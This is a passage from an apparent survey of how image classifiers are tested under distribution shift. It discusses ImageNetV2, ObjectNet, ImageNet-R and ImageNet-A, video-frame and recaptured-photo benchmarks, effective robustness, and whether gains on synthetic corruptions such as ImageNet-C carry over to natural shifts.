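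If α and β are both 2, as in their illustration, and there are ten workers, 29% of the matched set is in effect unfiltered Flickr images. With forty workers, the share would be 9%.

Engstrom and colleagues then measured the real sets again with forty workers per picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. Both figures are higher than in the first experiment, probably because they hired only workers with good records. When they reweighted ImageNetV2 to match the original's new frequencies, the average accuracy drop shrank from 11.7 ± 1.0 points to 5.7. The new frequencies were still a little noisy, and when they modelled that noise statistically, the drop shrank to 3.6 ± 1.5 points.

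The 3.6-point figure depends on the model they fitted, but they also ran a test that doesn't use one. They rebuilt the matched set from the original experiment's data, using five workers' answers per picture instead of ten. Fewer answers mean more noise, which should increase the bias, and the accuracy drop grew from 12 points to 14.

Classifiers still misclassify ImageNetV2 pictures as often as Recht and colleagues reported, but according to the reanalysis, about 8 of the nearly 12 points of lost accuracy come from pictures that people also find harder to match to the label. The same effect may account for some of the rest, since ImageNet's pictures passed checks by two successive groups of workers and the new ones passed only the second check. The correction also weakens the finding that better classifiers lose less accuracy. Each extra point on ImageNet went with 1.13 ± 0.05 points on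 ImageNetV2 before the correction and 1.01 ± 0.09 after it.

### Commissioning photographs

In photographs from the web, a teapot usually stands upright on a table, and a network can learn to use the table as a clue. Barbu and colleagues built ObjectNet to remove such clues. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes how crowd workers took the pictures, with controls on the background, the object's rotation and the viewpoint. The collectors ask for a particular object, so the label is set before the picture is taken.

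ImageNet classifiers can be scored only on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, which have 18,574 pictures according to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022). Their accuracy on ObjectNet was about 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. For a fair comparison with ObjectNet, or any other set that covers fewer classes than ImageNet, Taori and colleagues use only the pictures of the same classes from the original ImageNet test set. ObjectNet's licence forbids tuning a model on it and requires anyone who posts one of its pictures online to keep the picture's one-pixel red border.

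Despite the controls, the drop of 40 to 45 points overstates how sensitive classifiers are to pose and background, because other things also changed. ImageNet pictures often show one isolated object, while ObjectNet pictures tend to show several. In *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), Borji objects that Barbu and colleagues ran classifiers on whole cluttered scenes instead of the part containing the object. A classifier that correctly named a kettle would be marked wrong if the label was the teapot next to it. Taori and colleagues note that Borji also found doubtful labels, but that a substantial drop remained after he allowed for them, so a good part of the effect seems to be real.

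### Drawings and other renditions

*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch because networks rely heavily on fine texture, which people consider superficial. A sketch of a zebra shows the outline of its body but little of the colour or texture of its coat. The set matches ImageNet's validation set in classes and size.

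ImageNet-R covers more kinds of rendition and fewer classes. Its makers searched Flickr for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon" and had Mechanical Turk workers select the images that were renditions of the right class, according to *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020). They chose the 200 classes partly by how easy it was to find renditions, which are easier to find for strawberries than for radiators. They also avoided classes that workers would struggle to check, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers. In the tests by Taori and colleagues, the best classifier without extra training data labeled 57.8% of ImageNet-R images correctly.

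ImageNet-R labels a cartoon of a lighthouse as "lighthouse". ImageNet instructed its workers to avoid drawings and paintings, so the cartoon would not have belonged in that class under ImageNet's rule. Most people would still label it "lighthouse", and a network that recognises shapes should too. But ImageNet-R is a case of covariate shift only if its labelling rule applies to both ImageNet and ImageNet-R.

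### Keeping the pictures a classifier gets wrong

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected ImageNet-A by throwing away everything that ResNet-50 could handle. For the dragonfly class, they went through these steps:

1. They downloaded 81,413 dragonfly pictures from iNaturalist, a website where people post sightings of wildlife.
2. They ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each picture. If either version got any crop right, or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence, they deleted the picture. This left 8,925.
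3. They limited how often any one confusion could appear, so that a few common mistakes would not fill the set. This left 1,452.
4. Graduate students picked 80 clear pictures that showed only one class.

About one downloaded dragonfly in a thousand survived. The students themselves could label roughly 90% of the finished set. A newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.17% right, while ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% or more on normal pictures of the same 200 classes. (Comparing 2.17% with ResNet-50's 76% on all 1,000 classes would understate the fall, since Hendrycks and colleagues left out classes that are easy to confuse.)

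The filter guarantees ResNet-50 a score near zero, so the 2.17% doesn't measure how often the model fails on dragonflies in general. The filter also affects how other classifiers' scores rise. Taori and colleagues plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on normal pictures of the same classes, and the slope changed at ResNet-50. Weaker classifiers all scored near 0.5%, the accuracy expected from guessing among 200 classes. Above ResNet-50, each extra percentage point on normal pictures came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A.

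An invented example shows where the bend comes from. Out of 1,000 pictures, ResNet-50 gets 900 right, and the filter keeps the other 100. A weaker network gets 850 right, but ResNet-50 also got nearly all of those right, so perhaps 2 of them are among the 100 that remain. A stronger network gets 920 right, including 898 that ResNet-50 got right and 22 that it got wrong. Going from 85% to 90% on the full pool does not raise the score on the filtered set, but going from 90% to 92% raises it to 22%, because the filter kept all the pictures that the stronger network gets right and ResNet-50 gets wrong.

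Rapid progress on ImageNet-A exaggerates how much classifiers have improved. Taori and colleagues compare ImageNet-A with Swag, a language test filtered in a similar way. The best model scored 59% when Swag came out, and a new model reached 86% two months later, just above a human expert's score.

ImageNet-A is also difficult for networks other than ResNet-50. Hendrycks and colleagues tested vision transformers, which have a very different design, and the best reached only 28.2% accuracy. They also found recognisable causes for the errors, such as classifiers' tendency to label hummingbird feeders as hummingbirds and to associate snow with shovels. ImageNet-A helps researchers find such weaknesses, but it is a poor guide to how often they matter.

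### Neighbouring video frames

Nearby frames in a video differ only slightly, without any editing. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) took one "anchor" frame from each of 3,139 videos, plus up to ten frames before it and ten after, about a third of a second each way. They mapped ImageNet's narrow classes, such as individual dog breeds, to the broader classes used in video data sets, such as "dog".

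Neighbouring frames can look quite different when the camera or the object moves fast, so four annotators compared every frame with its anchor frame. They dropped about a fifth of the pairs, mostly for visible changes or wrong labels. They also corrected the labels of 834 anchor frames in one of the two source collections.

Shankar and colleagues count a video as correct only if the classifier gets every remaining frame right. For a classifier *f* and *N* anchor frames $a_i$ with labels $y_i$,

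$$\text{acc}_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{b\,\in\,\mathcal{N}(a_i)} \mathbb{1}\big[f(b)=y_i\big]$$

where $\mathcal{N}(a_i)$ is the set of frames similar to the anchor and the bracket is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The median drop from anchor accuracy to worst-frame accuracy was 16 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 10 on YTBB-Robust. The human review had little effect on this. Without it, the drop for one well-trained network would have been only one or two points larger.

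The worst-frame rule matters much more. If a classifier were right on 98% of frames and its errors were independent, it would get all 21 frames of a video right only 65% of the time. Real errors cluster, so the effect is smaller in practice. *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* (Gu and colleagues, 2019) had used similar videos with a more lenient measure. Shankar and colleagues report that the best classifiers lost only about 3% there, and they attribute the difference mainly to the measure. The worst-frame figure is the relevant one for a car that brakes on a single misread frame, but it greatly understates how well a car would do if it took a vote over many frames.

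### Pictures from real tasks

The shifts in WILDS, a collection of data sets with their own training pictures, come from the way people already gather data. In one data set, the task is to decide whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour, and the test slides come from a hospital that supplied none of the training slides. The patients, staining and scanner may all differ, but the task stays the same. Another data set contains wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, with some cameras set aside for testing.

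*A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*, by Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari, starts from 39,189 pictures that blind people had taken to ask sighted helpers what was in front of them. Each picture already had five captions, and the researchers kept the pictures where at least two captions named a suitable ImageNet class. Three paid workers then ticked the classes they could see in each picture, and a class became a label if at least two of them ticked it. Many pictures show more than one object, so a prediction counts as correct if it matches any of the picture's labels.

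The 100 classifiers tested were between 15.7 and 42.3 points less accurate than on ImageNet. The best, VOLO, fell from 87.0% to 57.2%. This comparison is less exact than the others because the ImageNet figure covers all 1,000 classes. Image flaws explain only part of the loss, as accuracy was still 12.6 to 38.1 points lower on pictures without flaws. The most common flaw was poor framing, which affected 3,755 of the 7,147 pictures with quality labels, and ImageNet-C has no corruption that imitates it. Rotated pictures were less common but harder, and accuracy on them was about 15 points lower than on flawless pictures.

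VizWiz-Classification is the closest of the ImageNet sets to real use, but it leaves out pictures too poor to caption and objects outside the 200 classes. Blind users would have wanted help with both. Ten classes cover more than half of the pictures.

A "natural" test set is one whose pixels nobody edited, which doesn't make it a sample of what any classifier will meet in use. Recht and colleagues got a 2-point gain and a 12-point loss in accuracy from one pool of unedited photographs. They estimate that the same pool could have produced a test set with even lower accuracy, whose images were correctly labelled and, on average, picked by more than half of the workers. To forecast errors on the road, the makers of a traffic-sign classifier would need pictures in the same proportions as their cars encounter them, including the blurred and half-hidden signs that a careful collector would throw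 out.

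## Whether corruption scores predict performance under natural shifts

Corrupted test sets are easier to make than natural ones, so developers would like to improve a classifier on ImageNet-C and expect the gain to carry over to unedited photographs. Comparing accuracies on the two kinds of test set is not enough to show whether the gain carries over, because a classifier that is better in general will tend to score higher on both.

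### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two classifiers. The first gets 80% right on the standard test set and 75% on a shifted one, while the second gets 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on both sets, but its accuracy drops 14 points on the shifted set, compared with 5 for the first.

To separate robustness from accuracy, they estimate how well an ordinary classifier with the same standard accuracy would do on the shifted set. Write acc₁ for accuracy on the standard set, acc₂ for accuracy on the shifted set, and β for the function that turns the first into a forecast of the second. The effective robustness of a classifier *f* is what it achieves beyond the forecast:

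$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Suppose β(80%) is 68% and β(90%) is 80% (invented values). The first classifier has an effective robustness of 75 − 68 = 7 points, and the second has 76 − 80 = −4 points. On the shifted pictures, the first does better than ordinary classifiers with the same standard accuracy and the second does worse, even though the second makes slightly fewer mistakes than the first.

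The function β comes from data. Taori and colleagues took 78 "standard" networks, which had trained only on ImageNet and without any special method for robustness, and fitted a line to their accuracies after a logit transformation:

$$\ln\frac{\beta(x)}{1-\beta(x)} = a + b\,\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

The invented values above correspond to *a* = −0.33 and *b* = 0.78. The transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, counts for more than a rise from 50% to 51%. Relative mCE is based on the assumption that equally robust classifiers lose the same number of points, whereas effective robustness is based on the losses of real networks.

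An effective robustness of zero means that a classifier is ordinary, and ordinary classifiers may lose a great deal of accuracy. A positive value can mislead too, because a training method can raise it by lowering standard accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, which compares a network *f′* trained with some method to the same network *f* trained without it:

$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_2(f') - \text{acc}_2(f)$$

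If the first classifier in the example were the second one retrained with a new method, the method would have raised effective robustness by 11 points, but τ would be 75 − 76 = −1. The retrained classifier would make more errors on the shifted pictures and many more on the standard ones. A useful method needs both a positive gain in effective robustness and a positive τ.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered by an attacker, can produce positive effective robustness but negative relative robustness. On the worst frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 had an average effective robustness of 4.3 points and an average relative robustness of −8.5 points.

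### What 204 networks showed

In a 2020 study, Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks under 213 conditions. Besides the 78 standard networks, they included networks trained or designed for robustness and networks trained on far more data than ImageNet contains. The conditions included 38 types of corruption, most at several severities, as well as adversarial attacks and the natural test sets.

The linear baseline fitted the standard networks closely. Their ImageNet accuracy explained nearly all the variation in their accuracy on ImageNetV2 (*r*² = 1.00), and most of it on ObjectNet (0.95) and on single frames from ImageNet-Vid-Robust (0.95) and YTBB-Robust (0.83).

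They then took the other networks and checked whether those with high effective robustness on synthetic changes also had it on natural test sets. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean no linear relation:

| Natural test set | Correlation with average corruption robustness | Correlation with average adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 |
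| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst frames | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| YTBB-Robust, worst frames | 0.52 | 0.70 |

Taori and colleagues conclude that synthetic robustness predicts natural robustness weakly at best. Their conclusion fits the first four rows. The correlations on video frames are moderate, likely because video contains motion blur and compression, which the corruptions imitate.

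A large gain on corrupted pictures can come with little gain on ImageNetV2. A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment, two methods that distort the training pictures, got 58.3% of corrupted pictures right on average, against 41.6% for a plain ResNet-50 with almost the same clean accuracy. Its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.08 points, against −0.77 for the plain one. Another plain ResNet-50 in the study had −0.36, so differences of half a point may well be chance.

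The same sampling noise slightly weakens the case against corruption scores. Most of the listed networks lie within about 1.5 points of the ImageNetV2 baseline, and an accuracy near 65% measured on 10,000 images has a sampling error of about half a point. Random errors of that size pull any correlation towards zero, so the true correlation is probably somewhat stronger than 0.25. It would still have little practical use, because there is so little effective robustness on ImageNetV2 to predict.

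Robustness to a single corruption sometimes correlated more strongly with robustness to natural shifts than the average over all corruptions did. For brightness changes, the correlation was 0.56 on ImageNetV2 and 0.48 on ObjectNet when the altered images were saved as JPEGs. Without the extra compression, it was only 0.34 and 0.11, so compression mattered as much as the choice of corruption. A ResNet-50 trained on brightness changes had an effective robustness of −0.28 on ImageNetV2, hardly different from the plain networks. So a corruption can be a fair indicator of robustness to a natural shift even if training on it does not help.

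### More diverse training data

Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that raised effective robustness on several natural test sets. On ImageNetV2 the gains were small. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and some networks pretrained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5. One of the best networks, trained with 300 million extra images, lost 7.5 points, compared with a baseline prediction of 8.6.

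The amount of data does not explain these gains by itself. Another network trained on the same 300 million pictures had an effective robustness of −0.23. Taori and colleagues also trained networks on random subsets of ImageNet, from a half down to a thirty-second of the data, and on subsets of 500, 250 and 125 classes. More data raised accuracy on both the standard and the shifted test set, but the networks stayed on the same line. These experiments only go up to the size of ImageNet, so they do not show whether adding random data beyond that size helps.

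On ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons, paintings and other renditions, extra data gave up to 29.1 points of effective robustness. But Instagram users post many drawings, which ImageNet's collectors tried to exclude, so ImageNet-R may not have been much of a shift for the networks trained on Instagram. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested this explanation on CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures. The study sorted LAION, a huge collection of such pictures from the web, into photographs and renditions, and trained CLIP on controlled mixtures of the two. When trained on only one kind, CLIP did about as badly on the other as networks trained on ImageNet. This suggests that diverse data help mainly by including pictures like those in the test. The same question arises for corruptions when the training pictures come from the web.

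### Real blur, renditions and shop fronts

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks's group disputed the split between synthetic and natural robustness. They tested two methods of altering training images, AugMix and their own DeepAugment, neither of which uses ImageNet-C's corruptions. AugMix combines randomly chosen simple operations, such as shifting the picture or reducing its number of colours. DeepAugment randomly disturbs the internal values of a network that normally reproduces or sharpens pictures, then passes each training photograph through it. The output is distorted but still shows the same object.

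The group's most direct test of whether results on simulated blur hold for real blur used 1,000 pictures from Flickr, found by searching for the names of 100 ImageNet classes together with the word "blurry". Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these pictures, and the combination of AugMix and DeepAugment had the lowest error. Better general accuracy cannot explain its lead, since the combination barely changes accuracy on clean pictures. The set is small and covers only blur.

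Transfer to ImageNet-R is more surprising, because none of ImageNet-C's corruptions turns a photograph into a cartoon. AugMix and DeepAugment together cut ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%, while its error on ordinary pictures of the same classes stayed at about 8%. Taori and colleagues confirmed this in their own collection, with an effective robustness of 10.2 points. They also found that corruption robustness and ImageNet-R robustness had a correlation of 0.76 among networks that used robustness methods other than adversarial training or extra data, compared with 0.35 overall.

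The likely explanation is that both methods disturb fine surface texture during training, and blur and drawing remove the same texture. A network that has learned to use outlines instead should therefore do better on both blurred images and drawings.

Hendrycks's group also built two test sets in which texture stays much the same, and there the methods hardly helped. In the first, networks learned to sort shop fronts into 20 kinds of business from 200,000 Google Street View pictures, all taken in North America in 2019 with a new camera system. The test sets changed one thing at a time. All figures are error rates in percent:

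| Training method | Same source | Old camera | 2017 | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-50 | 27.2 | 28.6 | 27.7 | 56.7 |
| AugMix | 26.6 | 28.0 | 26.5 | 55.4 |
| DeepAugment | 30.5 | 31.2 | 30.2 | 59.1 |

With every training method, the error roughly doubled in France, where buildings and shop signs look different. The second set contains pictures of clothes and varies the garment's size, how much of it is hidden, the viewpoint or the zoom. On a multi-label measure with a maximum of 100, a plain ResNet-50 scored 77.6 under familiar conditions and averaged 55.1 under the eight changes. AugMix raised these scores to 80.4 and 57.3, but the drop between them was about the same, at 23.1 points compared with 22.5.

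In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, gains on synthetic corruptions carry over to natural shifts that change texture and fine detail, but there is little sign that they carry over to changes in what the objects look like or how the photographer framed them. The paper calls its results on renditions and real blur a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, but its results on shop fronts and clothes support only this narrower claim.

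### Choosing corruptions that predict better

ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions may be a poor selection. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) searched 40 corruptions for selections that predict natural robustness better.

They first measured how far two corruptions overlap, meaning how far training on one helps with the other. They trained network *m*₁ on corruption 1, network *m*₂ on corruption 2, and a standard network *s* on clean pictures. With *R* for a network's accuracy on corrupted pictures divided by its accuracy on clean ones, the overlap is

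$$O_{1,2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_2^{m_1}-R_2^{s}}{R_2^{m_2}-R_2^{s}} + \frac{R_1^{m_2}-R_1^{s}}{R_1^{m_1}-R_1^{s}}\right)\right\}$$

Suppose the standard network keeps 40% of its accuracy on blurred images, a network trained on blur keeps 80%, and one trained on noise keeps 60%. Training on noise then gives half the gain of training on blur. If training on blur gives 30% of the gain of training on noise when both are tested on noisy images, the overlap between blur and noise is the average of 0.5 and 0.3, which is 0.4.

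A clustering program sorted the 40 corruptions by their overlaps into six categories. Five clearly correspond to spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained damage and colour distortions, while the sixth is mixed. On 21 other networks, robustness to two corruptions from the same category had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.10 for corruptions from different categories. A network's robustness to one kind of blur is therefore fair evidence of its robustness to another, but almost no evidence of its robustness to colour distortions.

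Laugros and colleagues then generated thousands of corruption sets and compared the networks' results on them with results on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch. Three properties of a set made a difference:

- The number of categories. Sets of six corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the natural test sets when they covered two categories, and 0.72 when they covered all six.
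- Balance. Among sets of 12 corruptions that covered all six categories, the correlation was 0.74 when each category had two members and fell to 0.68 in the most lopsided sets.
- Size. With all six categories equally represented, going from 6 to 18 corruptions raised the correlation from 0.72 to 0.75.

ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P had average correlations between 0.65 and 0.70, so the improvement is modest. It is larger on some test sets, such as ImageNet-R, where the balanced sets of 18 reached 0.71 and neither older benchmark got above 0.57. On ImageNetV2, both older benchmarks did better, with correlations of at least 0.86 compared with 0.79 for the new sets. Laugros and colleagues have no explanation for this.

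These correlations are mostly above 0.6, whereas the earlier study by Taori and colleagues found values near zero, but the two studies measured different things. Laugros and colleagues measured how many points of accuracy a network loses, without subtracting the loss expected from its standard accuracy. They state that their networks have comparable standard accuracies, but the networks include versions of ResNet-18 and ResNeXt-101, whose clean errors differed by about 9 points in the first ImageNet-C results. If more accurate networks lose less on both kinds of test, the losses will correlate even when no network is more robust than its standard accuracy predicts. The two studies also used different networks, so it is hard to say how much of the gap between their correlations comes from the difference in measures.

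Corruption scores predict performance under natural shifts partly because both depend on general accuracy. They are still good predictors for choosing among several trained networks. To test whether a training method adds robustness, a researcher has to control for accuracy, and corruption scores are then much weaker predictors.

### Photographing the pictures again

Some benchmark images are made by photographing existing pictures with a real camera under controlled light, an approach between simulating corruptions and collecting new photographs. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) built ImageNet-ES this way in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*. In a dark room with two ceiling lamps, they showed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen and photographed each one many times, with the lamps on and off, for a total of 202,000 captures. They varied the camera's ISO (the sensor's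 sensitivity to light), shutter speed (how long light reaches the sensor) and aperture (the size of the lens opening). The labels carry over from the originals, as on ImageNet-C, but the noise and lost contrast come from a real sensor.

To compare simulated with physical damage, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50, which means that they continued the training of a finished network on a small set of pictures. They then tested it on the same 200 classes in three versions, with these accuracies in percent:

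| Fine-tuning pictures | Originals | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped, resized and mirrored | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| Also with simple colour changes | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| Also with AugMix and DeepAugment | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| As in the first row, but half of them recaptured | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| As in the third row, but half of them recaptured | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

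Adding AugMix and DeepAugment raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 5.7 points but lowered it on ImageNet-ES by 1.3 points. Fine-tuning on recaptured pictures raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES by 6.2 points and changed it little on ImageNet-C. Part of that gain may come from adapting to the studio setup, since the fine-tuning and test pictures were captured from the same screen with the same camera.

Fine-tuning on about a thousand original images is a weak test of methods designed for full training, and another experiment by Baek and colleagues suggests the opposite. A ResNet-50 trained throughout with AugMix and DeepAugment classified 61.4% of images correctly across all manual camera settings, compared with 50.2% for a plain ResNet-50. But they list the AugMix and DeepAugment network as also trained on the larger ImageNet-21K, so the gain could come from the data, the distortions or both.

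The settings in ImageNet-ES are harsher than those of everyday photographs. According to *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025), ISO values range from 200 to 12,800 in the ImageNet-ES validation set and from 50 to 3,200 in FlickrExif, a collection of photographs from Flickr. ImageNet-ES also consists of photographs of a screen, which gives off its own light, unlike most objects. To address this, Baek's group created ImageNet-ES Diverse, introduced in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025), which has 192,000 captures of printed pictures. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) reports that it has six lighting conditions, compared with two in the original.

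Printing brings problems of its own. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, took 20 of the pictures from ImageNet-ES Diverse and repeated the procedure with two print sizes and different zooms. At the small size, a typical picture is about 2 centimetres wide on the page. At the large size it is 13 centimetres wide. These are accuracies in percent with the camera's automatic exposure:

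| Captures | Average of 12 networks | Plain ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with AugMix and DeepAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-ES Diverse, same 20 pictures | 28.4 | 11.7 | 26.0 |
| Small print | 53.9 | 20.0 | 64.3 |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9 | 30.0 | 61.0 |
| Large print | 86.3 | 70.0 | 71.0 |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6 | 71.3 | 71.7 |

Print size alone changed average accuracy by 32 points, with the same camera, lamp and source pictures. A low score on recaptured pictures can therefore come from the printing as much as from the light or the sensor. Printing can also change which method scores best. Lens, the method that ImageNet-ES Diverse was built to evaluate, chooses the exposure that makes the classifier most confident. It beat automatic exposure by 20.6 points on the released captures of these 20 pictures but fell slightly behind it in all four new versions. Yuan and colleagues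 also photographed four real objects (a dog, two cars and a frog, most of them scale models), and Lens trailed automatic exposure by 11 points on those.

In the last two columns, AugMix and DeepAugment raised accuracy by 44 points on small prints, where the capture had lost much of the fine detail, and by one point on large prints, where the detail had survived. The sizes of these gains are uncertain because the test used 20 pictures. Still, the pattern agrees with the results on real blur. It may also explain why tests on recaptured pictures disagree about these methods, because some captures mainly lose detail while others are too dark or too bright.

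### When accuracy stays on the line

Accuracy on ImageNetV2 closely tracks accuracy on ImageNet. This is an example of "accuracy on the line", a pattern in which accuracy on a shifted test set rises steadily with accuracy on the original across many networks. It makes forecasting easier, because the original test set is enough to rank networks for the new one. But it may also mean that the new set does not test what its makers hoped.

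Spurious cues are features that go with a label in the training data without being part of what it means, such as snow in pictures of shovels. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) argue that a test set able to expose reliance on such cues should not show a strong positive relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, and that most popular benchmarks do show one.

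ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits with artificial colours, illustrates this reasoning. Suppose the colour matches the label in 90% of the training pictures. A classifier that uses only colour gets 90% right on similar pictures, 80% on a test set where the match is 80%, and 10% on one where it is 10%. A classifier that uses only shape might get 75% on all three. The colour classifier is more accurate on both the original and the mildly shifted set, so accuracy on the original set ranks the two correctly for the mild shift. Only the set with a 10% match reveals that the colour classifier has not learned to recognise digits.

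Experiments in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) follow this pattern. Ordinary training methods kept high accuracy when the colour cue pointed the usual way but did poorly when it was reversed. Adding training data with a weaker cue in the usual direction left a wide gap between typical and worst accuracy, while adding data with a reversed cue made the gap much smaller. This may partly explain why diverse data help only in some cases, since new images can correct a misleading cue only if they include cases where it fails.

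The argument limits what a good result on ImageNetV2 can prove. A network that recognises shovels by the snow around them would keep its accuracy on any new set where shovels still appear in snow, however carefully the collectors had checked the labels. This does not make ImageNetV2 a bad test set, because Recht and colleagues wanted to repeat the original collection and so had no reason to reverse any cue.

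### Which gains carry over

| Natural change | Do gains on corruptions carry over? |
|---|---|
| Real blur and other loss of fine detail | Yes, on small test sets |
| Cartoons, paintings and other renditions | Yes for training that disturbs texture, unreliably for other methods |
| Video frames | Partly; adversarial training raises effective robustness but often lowers accuracy |
| A fresh collection of photographs, or new poses and backgrounds | Hardly, once general accuracy is taken out |
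| Another country's shop fronts, or garments at another size or angle | No clear gain |
| Dim light and unusual camera settings | Unsettled; results depend on the capture method |

A better corruption score suggests that the car's traffic-sign classifier will make fewer mistakes when the camera is slightly out of focus, but gives little reason to expect fewer mistakes in a country whose signs have a different design. Most of the evidence for this comes from networks built in 2020 or earlier and trained on ImageNet alone. Newer networks lose less accuracy on recaptured pictures. On ImageNet-ES with automatic exposure, the largest version of DINOv2, trained on 142 million pictures, fell from 94.7% to 84.3%, while a plain ResNet-50 fell from 86.3% to 32.2%.

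## When training data already contain the test corruptions

DINOv2's training pictures probably include many dim and blurred ones, so its good accuracy on recaptured pictures may come more from training on similar pictures than from an ability to handle new conditions. Similarly, a network's accuracy on ImageNet-C's foggy pictures shows how well it handles that kind of fog, regardless of its training data, but this accuracy is evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar conditions only if the training pictures contained nothing like the fog.

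Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the 15 test corruptions for this reason, but their rule doesn't cover training images altered in ways that only resemble a test corruption, or web images that already contain blur, noise and compression.

### Augmentations that look like the test

Augmentation means altering training pictures at random, for example by shifting, tilting or recolouring them. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained several CIFAR-10 networks, each with one kind of alteration, and tested them on motion blur, which none had trained on. The networks trained with geometric alterations such as shifts clearly beat a plain network, while those trained with colour changes did no better than it. The training method overlaid altered copies of each picture, and a stack of slightly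 shifted copies looks like a blur.

To measure such resemblance, they describe each alteration *t* by its average effect on the values in a network's last hidden layer, written $\hat f$:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big]$$

They then draw a large sample *A* of alterations from an augmentation method and find the one closest to the average effect of a corruption *c*. They call the result the minimal sample distance:

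$$d_{\text{MSD}} = \min_{a \in A}\ \big\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)] \big\|$$

Suppose there are only two internal values, and a corruption changes them by (4, 0) on average. Of 100 alterations sampled from an augmentation, 99 change nothing and one changes the values by (4, 1). The minimal sample distance is 1, the distance between that one alteration and the corruption's average. The distance between the two averages is 3.96, so by that measure the augmentation would seem almost unrelated to the corruption.

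Mintun and colleagues use the minimum because a network can learn from rare examples. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the mixture contained almost no impulse noise.

They also trained a network with each of the 512 possible combinations of nine simple alterations. For 12 of CIFAR-10-C's 15 corruptions, augmentations closer to the corruption tended to give lower error on it, with a rank correlation between distance and error above 0.6. The correlation was 0.90 for impulse noise but only 0.33 for JPEG compression and 0.27 for brightness, so distance does not predict error well for every corruption.

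Another experiment used AugMix, which normally produces millions of different alterations during training. A fixed set of about 1,000, chosen at random, worked as well as the full method. About 100 worked slightly better than the full method when they were those closest to the test corruptions, while choosing the most distant ones lowered accuracy by about 5 points. Much of AugMix's benefit on this test therefore comes from a small number of alterations that happen to resemble the corruptions.

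### ImageNet-C-bar

If augmentations help by resembling the test corruptions, they should help less on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar to check this. They wrote 30 new corruptions, adapted from image filters and noise patterns available online, and chose severities so that a ResNet-50 with standard training had about the same error as on ImageNet-C. From 100,000 candidate sets, they identified the ten types furthest from ImageNet-C, which include sparkles, a checkerboard of blanked-out squares, and concentric waves.

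Without the matching of difficulty, the search would probably have picked the harshest corruptions, and every network would have done worse on them. With it, a plain ResNet-50 provides a fixed starting point. The error rates below are for ResNet-50 trained in different ways, in percent. The last column divides each method's improvement over plain training on ImageNet-C-bar by its improvement on ImageNet-C:

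| Training method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 58.1 | 57.7 | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 65% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 13% |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60% |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 55% |

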